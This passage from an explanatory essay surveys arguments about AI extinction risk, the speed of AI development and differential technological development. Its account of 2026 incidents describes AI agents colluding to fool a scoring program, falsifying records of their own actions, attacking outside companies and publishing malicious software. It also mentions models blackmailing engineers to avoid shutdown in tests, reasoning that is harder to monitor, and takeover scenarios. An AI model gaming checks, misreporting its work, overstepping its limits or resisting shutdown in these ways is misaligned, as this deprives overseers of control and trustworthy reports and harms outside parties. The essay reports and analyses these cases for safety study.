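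Yudkowsky and Soares think few goals are best served by a world full of free and healthy people. An AI could have reason to kill people even if it did not hate them, because they use land and energy that it could put to other uses, and they might switch it off or build a rival. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to found, as writing that such an AI would wipe out humanity "either directly or as a side-effect of other operations". Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would lose the contest, even if no one can predict how, just as a beginner can expect to lose to a strong chess program without being able to predict its moves.

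Finally, they argue that engineers would get no second attempt at aligning a superintelligence. Engineers have to align the AI while it is too weak to resist correction, and the alignment has to hold once the AI is strong enough to resist. No earlier test can fully reproduce the later conditions, because nobody can safely test an AI that is able to take over. They compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers can seldom repair after launch. They conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they call for a worldwide ban.

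Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that this account and Andreessen's manifesto both treat the future of AI as settled, which narrows the choices governments consider. The criticism fits Andreessen's upward spiral better than it fits this account, which is conditional, as the "If" at the start of the book's title indicates.

A better objection is that the argument works only if all six steps are true. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should put the chance of extinction by this route at 26%. To reach 95%, they would have to be more than 99% sure of each step. Yudkowsky has long distrusted calculations like this, because people who divide an argument into many stages tend to give each stage too low a probability and overlook other routes to the same outcome. But even a 26% chance of extinction is ample reason to object to rapid AI development.

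The comparison with natural selection seems to be the weakest step in the argument. Unlike natural selection, developers can examine a half-trained model, change the training and explain in words what they want. Models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about right and wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a model with the wrong goals might also pass every examination. Researchers have begun to run experiments on how far good behaviour in training carries over to new situations.

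Many readers want to know exactly how an AI would kill everyone. Nielsen explains that any answer will disappoint them, because a route that a person can describe in detail does not take superhuman intelligence to find. He is right, but his argument, like Deutsch's theory of progress, leaves sceptics with little they can check.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom made an argument that would apply even if nobody were building AI. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are technologies with mixed effects, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many white and grey balls and no black one, but they cannot put a ball back.

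He asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. They require materials that only a government can readily produce, but this is because of physics, not anyone's foresight. If people could make such a bomb at home from common materials, and one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, about 8,000 people today would have both the desire and the means.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless people change how they govern themselves. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things in secret, and no world authority can reliably stop states. People's motives also vary so much that almost any action will appeal to somebody. Bostrom does not claim to have shown that such a dangerous technology can be invented. The protections he considers include very intrusive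 surveillance and much stronger global government, which many people would regard as disasters in themselves.

Nielsen uses "recipe for ruin" to mean simple instructions that a small group with ordinary education could follow cheaply to do catastrophic damage. He thinks people will probably discover one if science continues under present institutions, and that superintelligence would make this happen sooner. An AI that obeyed its users perfectly would not remove the danger, because some users might belong to a doomsday cult. Nielsen presents this as his considered opinion and does not try to prove it. He says people who know physics or chemistry well often find it more plausible than economists do.

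A black ball is a transition risk, so drawing more slowly only delays it unless people use the time to prepare. Suppose one ball in a thousand is black, and it takes 30 years to build institutions that could survive drawing it. If people draw five balls a year, they have an 86% chance of finishing the institutions before they draw a black one. At ten a year, the chance falls to 74%. But if the institutions depend on wealth and new inventions, as they do in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, drawing faster would also shorten the 30 years.

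In a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes at length, the mathematician John von Neumann attributed the crisis of his time to "the rapidity of progress". He did not think people could stop progress or sort useful techniques from harmful ones in advance. The best he could recommend was a long series of small, correct decisions.

### Whether people can learn as they go

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI because developers will build capable AI gradually and devise countermeasures along the way. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) set out his reasoning, taken from a podcast interview, in *Why They Disagree*. If someone uses AI to manipulate people, for example, he expects each person's AI assistant to be at least as clever and to block the attempt as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs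 to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting and decisive lead.

If LeCun is right about this spread, the claim that a rogue superintelligence would win is weaker, because the superintelligence would face many other AIs of similar ability. But the spread would also give powerful tools to more people, including those who would misuse them. Spam filters are also a comforting example because a missed message does little harm. A defence that stops 99% of engineered plagues may not be good enough, even though that rate would be excellent for a spam filter.

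The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy takes the opposite view. He compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more. That standard is too strict, because people can live with bugs that do not lead to disaster, and a 0.01% annual risk of fatal failure would leave a 99% chance of surviving the century. Yampolskiy is more convincing when he says that companies recover from hacking but humanity would get no second chance after an existential catastrophe.

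Koçak and colleagues find that LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about what AI can do today and how bad extinction would be, but disagree about how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun's reassurance therefore depends on gradual development. Accelerationists cannot simply adopt it, because speeding up AI makes its development less gradual.

OpenAI and other developers have argued that releasing AI in stages is a safety measure, because users do things no tester would think of and it is better to discover a fault in a weak system than in a strong one. This is a good argument for releasing weak systems before strong ones, but it assumes that faults appear while they are still harmless and that developers have time to correct one model before they train the next. Correcting each model in time becomes harder as the interval between models shrinks.

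### The security incidents of 2026

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the incident. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises to do in isolation from one another. Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible, and many agents that received them looked for ways to cheat. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

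The agents divided the work of fooling the program that would score them, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Their written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their assignment. They also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records METR evaluated contained small falsifications. As far as METR could tell, the check they were trying to evade did not exist.

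METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 extremely long records. To read them, they had to rely heavily on AI, which they describe as often unreliable, and they lacked records of a small part of the relevant activity. The details may therefore change, but the main events are not in doubt.

Anthropic found four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. Each model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. It kept writing that its surroundings were simulated despite considerable evidence that they were not. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer hints that the targets were real, the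 model acknowledged the possible harm more often but still went ahead, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

These episodes are good evidence that developers do not fully understand what they have built. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe they were attacking a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that it should have relied less on their stated beliefs. It found no single cause when it searched the models' training.

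It is much less clear whether speed was to blame. People make configuration mistakes and set impossible exercises even when they are not in a hurry. To blame haste, an investigator would need evidence such as a test that a company skipped to meet a release date. The Decoder reports that METR wants deeper investigations into whether particular training runs caused misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedy would deal with it.

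Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned. So for this part of the danger, a practical solution existed, but people failed to apply it properly. Anthropic still supports pacing the development of the most advanced AI in a coordinated and verifiable way, so that safety research can keep up. Its knowledge of its own models gives its opinion weight, though such an agreement would also slow its rivals.

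The incidents provide even less evidence about extinction. Anthropic found no sign in its four cases that a model had goals beyond the exercise, tried to hide its actions or worked with other models. OpenAI's agents did cooperate and tamper with records, but they did so to pass a test. Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably claim that the incidents support the early steps of their argument, since they show the persistence the two describe in o1, on a much larger scale and with real victims. The later steps, about lasting goals that conflict with human survival, remain a forecast.

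Newer models behave somewhat better. In a simulated repeat of the most serious case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. LeCun would expect this improvement from developers who learn as they go. A rate of 30% is still alarming. Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

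### Whether safety research is keeping pace

Understanding would not lag behind ability if alignment research were advancing equally fast, and some of that research is going well. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied an earlier failure in which Claude 4 models, in fictional tests, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations and had not prepared them to act on their own.

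The researchers first trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in situations much like the tests. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave good reasons for resisting, it fell to about 3%. Training on very different examples, in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, brought the rate close to zero and took only a small fraction of the data that test-like examples needed for similar results. Training the model to advise others had also improved its own conduct.

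This is evidence against the view that training can teach only superficial habits. However, training directly on situations like the tests improved the test scores without improving results on separate audits, so a developer who used only that method could make a model look safer than it was.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from a related method. A model trained on documents about badly behaved AI behaved worse in situations that closely resembled the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, models behaved much the same whether their documents described well-behaved or badly behaved AI. Kutasov and colleagues, however, had found that the benefits of their documents lasted through later training. Success may therefore depend on details of the model and the documents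 that nobody yet understands well.

Anthropic had been using the methods that Kutasov and colleagues describe, among others, to improve its models since Claude Opus 4.5, but the later Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 were among the models that attacked real organisations. The models' good conduct had carried over to many new situations but failed in one that the testers had not thought of. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December 2026 for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

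AI might also speed up safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of Claude agents up to 48 hours to work on ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and obedience to disguised harmful requests. The agents proposed and tried training methods, built on one another's results, and reduced all ten faults. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

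Chen and his co-authors compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who proposed methods for seven of the faults. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, while the best human idea closed 20%. The comparison was uneven because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and his co-authors do not treat it as a direct comparison. An agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so the agents could be very useful even if each had worse ideas.

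The agents succeeded because they could measure their progress. With a benchmark for deception, they can find out within an hour whether a method has worked. Nobody had a benchmark for the fault that led Mythos 5 to attack real companies until after the attacks. Chen and colleagues conclude only that automating research on "well-characterized failures" may soon be practical. If AI speeds up safety research mainly on known faults, unknown faults will make up a growing share of the danger.

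Lindsey also reports that oversight is becoming harder. Developers often catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the clearest evidence for the premise that abilities grow faster than understanding, because the improvement that makes the models more capable also makes them harder to supervise.

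Lindsey's team once worked mainly on a long-term project to understand neural networks completely. Over the past year it has moved much of its effort to work that could help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. That is sensible when models are already misbehaving, but it suggests one way rapid development could do harm. Researchers who have to deal with each new model's problems have less time for the slow work that might explain all of those problems.

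### Competition and the time for testing

The companies that decide how long to test an AI do not bear all the losses if it causes an accident. If three more months of testing would remove a 1% chance of an accident costing the world $10 trillion, the tests are worth $100 billion to the world. But a company worth $500 billion cannot lose more than that, so the tests are worth only $5 billion to its shareholders. If releasing the product first would earn them $20 billion, they make more money by skipping the tests, and a rival that thinks the same way will make them more eager to do so.

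Some evidence suggests that companies feel this pressure. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers to assess new models from months to days. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Both accounts may be true. Automated tests can cover more cases in a day than people can in a month, but they check for failures that somebody has already thought of.

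Optimists can fairly say that competition also rewards safety, but as with jet airliners and CFCs, it does so only when customers notice the harm. No business wants to use an AI agent that might attack its suppliers, so a company with better-behaved models should win customers. Customers may still miss a fault that appears only in rare circumstances.

### Misuse, and AI as a defence

Most fears about misuse concern biology, because an engineered virus could spread far beyond its release site. AI models score well on written virology tests, sometimes better than experts. But a model that scores well may still be unable to help a beginner in a laboratory, where much of the skill is manual.

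Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models from mid-2025 without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Neither group received any training in the tasks.

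Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models were fairly good at giving step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often got genetic sequences wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. Its results are consistent with AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubling it. The group with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, which suggests a modest benefit. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range again included no effect. The trial also provides no evidence about trained biologists, who may be better able to notice when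 a model is wrong.

The models have improved a great deal since the trial, so its result cannot reassure anyone about those of late 2026. The participants finished in August 2025, and by the time the results appeared in February 2026, companies had already released more capable systems. Speed itself creates this problem, because a careful trial with human participants takes most of a year. If a new generation of models arrives every few months, regulators will always be reading about an older one.

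AI can help defenders as well as attackers, as LeCun expects, and Anthropic's incidents allowed a small test of this. Anthropic later ran its automated monitors on what the models had done. The monitors designed to block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it too accepted the model's insistence that everything was simulated. An AI assistant meant to protect its owner from manipulation might have the same weakness.

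Defence also works better in some fields than in others. A software company that finds a flaw can send a fix to millions of computers within days, although many owners will be slow to install it. Nobody can update human bodies that quickly. Nielsen points out that whether an invention is ruinous depends partly on what people already have when it arrives, so a virus that would devastate one population might not harm one that is already immune.

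## Steering technology instead of changing its overall speed

The order in which inventions arrive matters as well as the pace. A virus, for example, does less harm to people who are already immune. Some writers think the order matters more than the pace. They want people to build protective inventions sooner and dangerous ones later, rather than speed up or slow down technology as a whole.

### Differential technological development

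Nick Bostrom named this policy differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). He started from the premise that in a world of many independent powers, nobody can reliably ban a profitable technology that needs no rare materials or large factories. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, since a few smugglers do little damage, but a single violation could be fatal if the banned technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild. People can still influence how fast each technology develops and sometimes which comes first. In biology, for example, Bostrom wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

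Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into advice for governments, research funders and companies. They distinguish technologies that increase risk from three kinds that reduce it:

| Type | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Does harm or makes a catastrophe possible | Experiments that make a virus spread more easily |
| Safety | Makes the dangerous technology itself safer | Electronic locks on nuclear weapons |
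| Defensive | Protects people without changing the dangerous technology | Vaccines |
| Substitute | Provides the same benefit with less risk | Solar power instead of coal |

The locks on nuclear weapons are an example of why timing matters even within one project. Anders Sandberg, who also worked on the 2022 paper, says in *Differential Technology Development* that the American armed forces resented the locks, which came after the weapons, and may have set the codes to all zeros. He concludes that designers should build safety in from the start.

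The approach works only if somebody can foresee what a technology will do and can change when it arrives. Sandbrink and his co-authors think both are sometimes possible, and they kept that conclusion in the journal version of their paper, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). Their main precedent is clean energy. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time total shipments have doubled, so the early subsidies made panels cheap sooner.

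Sandberg also thinks it is easier to speed up a good technology than to stop a bad one. Suppose ten foundations consider a promising vaccine project, and each has a 30% chance of recognising its value. The chance that at least one pays for it is 97%. But if ten laboratories consider a dangerous experiment, and each has a 30% chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile, the chance that at least one goes ahead is also 97%, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Restraint therefore depends on everybody, while progress on defences needs only one willing funder.

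### Buterin's defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin gave the idea a more political form in *My techno-optimism*. He calls it defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, where the "d" can also stand for decentralisation, democracy or differential. He shares some of the effective accelerationists' impatience. For instance, he thinks American drug regulators are far too cautious and that delaying technology in general by even a decade would do great harm. But he wants to speed up the technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them.

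His list includes better ventilation, ultraviolet lamps against airborne germs, sewage tests that detect outbreaks early, and vaccines that any country could make. To protect computers, he wants secure chips and operating systems, along with cryptography that lets people prove they are citizens without revealing who they are. To counter misinformation, he likes Community Notes, which attaches a correction to a social media post when people who usually disagree with each other agree that the correction is helpful. He also wants towns to be able to manage without distant suppliers, because he expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains. He is more doubtful about weapons, because supporting them means assuming that the strongest country will always be on the right side.

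Buterin prefers decentralised defence for two reasons. The first is that when attack is easy, frightened people hand power to a protector, who may keep it. Switzerland, by contrast, could leave much of its government to small cantons partly because mountains made it hard to invade. He also thinks the authorities can be the source of the danger. In his follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), he points out that governments funded research that may have started the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization was slow to accept that the virus spread through the air.

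He found some support for this distrust in nine small polls on social media. He asked whether people would rather see a company, a government or an international body monopolise advanced AI, or have everyone wait ten years for it. In all nine polls, a majority chose to wait. People who answer a cryptocurrency founder's polls are not typical of the public, though there is no obvious reason to expect them to favour delay.

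AI safety researchers raised the objection that Buterin found most compelling. They told him that his programme might suit a world with fifty years to prepare, but that superintelligence could arrive in about six. His follow-up essay offers two responses. The first is to make users, companies that provide AI services and perhaps developers legally liable for the harm that AI does. He also suggests extending liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give hospitals and power companies a reason to secure their computers.

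If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received a signature each week from each of three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The bodies could not authorise some chips without authorising all of them, so no government could exempt its own army. This is an ingenious safeguard against favouritism, but any of the three bodies could halt most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, which fits poorly with a philosophy of decentralisation. Buterin regards both measures as temporary, because a program that needs a supercomputer now may run on a laptop in five years.

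Vitalik Buterin has continued to warn about AI. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Warns of the Catastrophic Potential of Superintelligent AI* (2025) reports his view that humanity is not good enough at aligning its values to ensure that superintelligence benefits everyone. In February 2026, after a developer described an autonomous AI agent, Buterin objected to "lengthening the feedback distance" between people and AI, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses "sanctuary technology", systems that keep people safe and help them coordinate without taking away their freedom.

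### How the order changes the risk

Buterin's follow-up essay imagines a pandemic in 2042. Simulations suggest that the virus would have been five times worse than Covid if it had struck twenty years earlier, but it disappears within two months. Most buildings already filter their air, and pocket testers beep when they detect the virus. About 60% of people put on a mask when their tester beeps and stay home if infected, which is enough to end the outbreak.

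Simple arithmetic shows why this could work. Suppose there are 100 cases, each infected person infects three others, and each round of infection takes five days. The tenth round, after 50 days, produces nearly six million new cases. If filters halve the spread, each person infects 1.5 others and the tenth round produces about 5,800. If masks and staying at home then cut the remaining spread by 40%, each person infects 0.9 others and the tenth round produces about 35. The filters would have given vaccine makers time and made modest precautions enough to end the outbreak, though filters alone would not have ended it.

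Air filters work against airborne viruses that nobody has seen before, so people can install them before anyone designs such a virus. They can also build vaccine factories in advance, even though they can't yet make the exact vaccine.

Now suppose people are developing both tools that let small groups design dangerous viruses and the kind of protection that Buterin describes. Once the tools exist, the chance of a catastrophic pandemic would be 1% a year without the protection and 0.1% with it.

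| Change | Tools arrive | Protection arrives | Chance of catastrophe within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | Year 20 | 10.5% |
| Everything comes twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 10 | 6.8% |
| Protection comes sooner | Year 10 | Year 12 | 3.7% |
| The order is reversed | Year 20 | Year 10 | 1.0% |

In every row, the world has both technologies by year 20. Doubling the pace cuts the risk by about a third, because people spend less time exposed, while reversing the order cuts it by nine tenths. Reversing the order may be hard, since the tools for designing viruses would probably also help researchers design medicines. But developing protection eight years earlier achieves most of the same reduction without delaying any technology.

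Cryptographers are already trying something similar. A large enough quantum computer could break most of the encryption that protects messages and bank accounts today, so cryptographers are replacing it before anyone has built one. Their position is unusually good because they know exactly what the threat is and the defence is mostly software. Even so, they have to finish well before such a computer exists, because a spy can record a message now and decrypt it years later.

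### Tools that serve both attack and defence

Many technologies are dual-use, meaning they can do harm as well as good. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) shows that this makes it hard to decide which ones to speed up. Even technologies that sound purely defensive can make attacks easier or more likely. When President Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, many analysts feared that a country safe from retaliation would be more willing to strike first. A vaccine can help an attacker who immunises his own side before releasing a disease. Brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain directly to a machine, might help people keep up with AI or help a government control people. Nielsen has heard some well-informed people call these devices obviously defensive and others call them obviously offensive.

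Bostrom's original paper has the same difficulty. It recommends surveillance, which Nielsen expects to increase risk by default, and getting superintelligence early. In 2002 Bostrom worried about tiny self-replicating machines, and he thought a superintelligence would shorten the dangerous period before people had defences against them. Nielsen replies that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He suspects that people's lists of protective technologies depend on the danger they are discussing most at the time. Yet he is coming to think that using superintelligence for defence may be essential, which he finds unsettling.

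Buterin answers that a principle can be useful despite hard cases, just as "freedom" is a useful word despite arguments about taxation. Nielsen agrees that people can often judge existing technologies well enough, and gives aircraft safety and flame-retardant building materials as examples. The second example is less reassuring, because asbestos was a flame-retardant building material and turned out to be harmful. Nielsen recommends that several independent groups regularly reassess whether a technology still reduces risk.

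### Predicting what an invention will do

Judging a technology before it exists is even harder. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he replied that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his research on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop stealth bombers.

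Sandberg thinks a technology's dangers are easier to predict when they come from its defining feature. Long before anybody built a nuclear bomb, physicists knew it would be far more destructive than ordinary bombs, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly. It is hardest for general-purpose technologies such as AI, which have many indirect effects. *Differential technological development: some early thinking* describes a simple model in which faster AI could easily reduce the risk of human extinction, but the result depends on numbers that are very hard to estimate, and other plausible values reverse it.

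This uncertainty favours defences that are useful even if the predicted attack never comes. Clean indoor air would prevent much ordinary illness, so a government that paid for it would not have wasted its money even if it was wrong about engineered viruses. The value of a defence with only one use, such as a missile shield, depends much more on the forecast.

### Paying for safety

Markets may not supply even the defences that everyone agrees on. Suppose a company would have to spend $100 a year per worker to filter its office air. The filters would save the company $60 in sick leave and save people outside the company $80, because its workers would infect fewer of them. Society would gain $40 per worker from the purchase, but the company would lose $40, so it does not buy the filters. A subsidy of $50 per worker would make them worth buying for the company.

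Nielsen calls the process by which people notice and correct harm the "safety loop". It worked well for jet airliners, but he thinks it works badly for many of the most important risks from technology. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), Nielsen complains that Buterin says profit will not lead technology in the right direction but doesn't specify how markets should change.

Nielsen has several proposals of his own, most of them still rough:

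- Governments could tax risky technologies and put the money into a venture capital fund for protective ones.
- An independent website could investigate AI accidents and keep a public database of them, much as Retraction Watch does for faulty scientific papers.
- Science funders could make it easier to start new fields of research, since the study of catastrophic risk has struggled to win recognition.
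- People could use dominant assurance contracts to pay for things that benefit everyone. Under such a contract, an organiser might promise to clean the air in a city's schools if 10,000 residents each pledge $50, and to return the money with a $5 bonus if too few sign up. Each resident then has a reason to pledge even if she expects the plan to fail.

The tax is the most promising because it would change what companies do without relying on their goodwill, but someone would have to price risks that are hard to measure. Nielsen acknowledges that his notes do more to define the problem than to solve it.

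Buterin relies partly on culture, hoping engineers will take pride in building protective technology. *reply to vitalik on d acc* objects that this culture would have to outlive everyone who now believes in it, and that incentives often shape culture. Buterin's later support for legal liability partly answers the objection, because fear of lawsuits does not depend on shared ideals.

### Who chooses the direction?

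Accelerationists object that steering technology gives planners too much power. The founders of effective accelerationism think the economy is too complex for regulators to steer, and Andreessen makes a similar argument, drawing on Hayek. Planners may also serve established industries. Sandberg notes that Canada banned margarine for more than sixty years, largely because dairy farmers lobbied against it, and that music and film companies lobbied the US Congress to outlaw record players and video recorders. The lobbyists often said they were protecting the public.

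The objection is much stronger against slowing technologies than against speeding them up. Anyone can pay for research on air filters without permission, but delaying a technology requires the power to stop other people from working on it. Governments already steer technology through research budgets and military contracts, so refusing to choose mostly leaves their earlier choices in place.

Buterin agrees that governments have used public goods as an excuse for heavy-handed planning, and he wants to spread the decisions among many people. He has promoted quadratic funding, which adds public money to private donations. To find a project's total, the organisers add up the square roots of the donations and square the result. If a hundred people give $1 each, their project gets $10,000, while a project with a single $100 donation gets only $100. In practice the organisers scale the sums down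 to fit their budget. The rule rewards broad support over wealth, but Buterin admits that it quickly becomes a popularity contest in which obscure but essential work gets little.

Nielsen has a different worry about power. Supporters of differential technological development assume, like accelerationists, that the cure for technology is more technology. That assumption gives more influence to the people who build technology, even though many others experience it as something done to them.

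### Defence against superintelligence

Safety-focused critics doubt that any of these defences would hold against a superintelligence. Buterin reasons that an AI trying to take over would have to hack computers, release a plague or manipulate people, and that better defences could block each route. But the AI needs only one route to work. If each of three defences stops nine attacks in ten, an AI that tries all three routes has a 27% chance of getting through at least once, and it might also find a fourth route that nobody had thought to guard.

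Buterin conceded in 2023 that building defences did not solve this problem. He doesn't trust a balance of power among many AIs either, because of his experience with Ethereum. One program once ran more than 70% of the computers that secure the network, and its share fell below 45% only after a deliberate campaign. A superintelligence that improved itself might pull ahead too fast for such a campaign to work. He would rather people merged with AI, starting with tools that keep a person involved at every step and moving on to brain-computer interfaces and perhaps to copying minds into computers. A serious weakness of this plan is that the defence could easily arrive after the danger, because brain implants need surgery and years of clinical trials, while AI, being software, can improve much faster.

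For AI, the safest order is to solve alignment before building superintelligence. Sandberg thinks disaster is likely if powerful AI comes first, and he would rather speed up safety research than try to ban AI, because demand for AI is so strong. But alignment research is dual-use too. A method that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product, which attracts more money to AI. Nielsen thinks some safety research has probably hastened superintelligence in this way.

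Many safety advocates therefore want to slow AI as well as build defences. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. McAleese considers slowing every risky technology together, so that delaying AI does not let another danger arrive first. He expects this coordination to be difficult, but he thinks delaying AI alone by an extra year might still reduce the total risk, because AI is probably the most dangerous of these technologies.

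## Whether AI development can be slowed

A plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 is useful only if people can carry it out, and many optimists think they can't. Opponents of delay often don't separate three claims: that slowing AI would be wrong because people need its benefits, that slowing it is impossible, and that a company or country that slows down alone only lets someone else take the lead. Bostrom's calculations of the best launch date address only the first claim. Someone could accept them, conclude that the world should wait nine years, and still doubt that anyone could enforce the delay.

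### The case that AI is inevitable

The boldest case for inevitability comes from Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can put barriers in its path, but they only postpone its arrival at the bottom. The argument has four steps:

1. Inventions depend on earlier inventions, so people have little choice about the order in which they make them. Nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses.
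2. Once the necessary earlier inventions exist, somebody soon makes the next one.
3. If a technology gives its owners a quick and overwhelming advantage that nothing else can provide, attempts to prevent it fail.
4. AI that can do any job without human help would give such an advantage, so somebody will build it.

Some evidence supports the second step. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day, 14 February 1876. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. They add that the Aztecs and the Spaniards, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, street grids, money and tax officials.

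These cases show that individual inventors are replaceable, but they are weaker evidence about whether laws can slow a technology. Bell and Gray filed at the same patent office, and one act of Congress could have stopped them both. The Aztecs are an awkward example too, because in 1519 the Spaniards had steel, guns and ocean-going ships and the Aztecs had none of these. Two societies can follow a similar path thousands of years apart, and a slowdown only has to change when a technology arrives.

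Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology, but deny that they can give it up altogether. If they are right, a permanent ban will fail, but a ten-year delay might work. They argue against a delay by appealing to the cures and abundance AI could bring, which is an argument that slowing AI would be wrong, not that it is impossible.

Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objects that this kind of determinism ignores the possibility that humanity will change. People coordinate badly now but may get better at it, and a civilisation that acted deliberately could choose among possible inventions. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, also rejects total determinism and thinks people can still favour some technologies over others.

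*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces confident forecasts of this sort back to the historian Henry Adams. In the 1900s Adams noticed how quickly coal output was doubling, extended the pattern to human thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge declared a technological "singularity" inevitable in 1983, and ten years later he added that the advantage of being first would be so great that people would stop at nothing to get it. Extrapolation has also misled sceptics. Theodore Modis, who expected growth to level off, fitted a curve to internet use and predicted a ceiling of about 72%, but the figure in the United States is now around 92%.

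Fisher and Severini asked in January 2025 whether AI would transform society at all. Some of their reasons for doubt, such as a shortage of training data, look weaker after the advances of 2026, but another of their points does not depend on how fast AI improves. They argue that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. A company that thinks nobody can stop its rivals has no reason to wait for them, and when they see it hurrying, they have no reason to wait either.

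### Technologies that people held back

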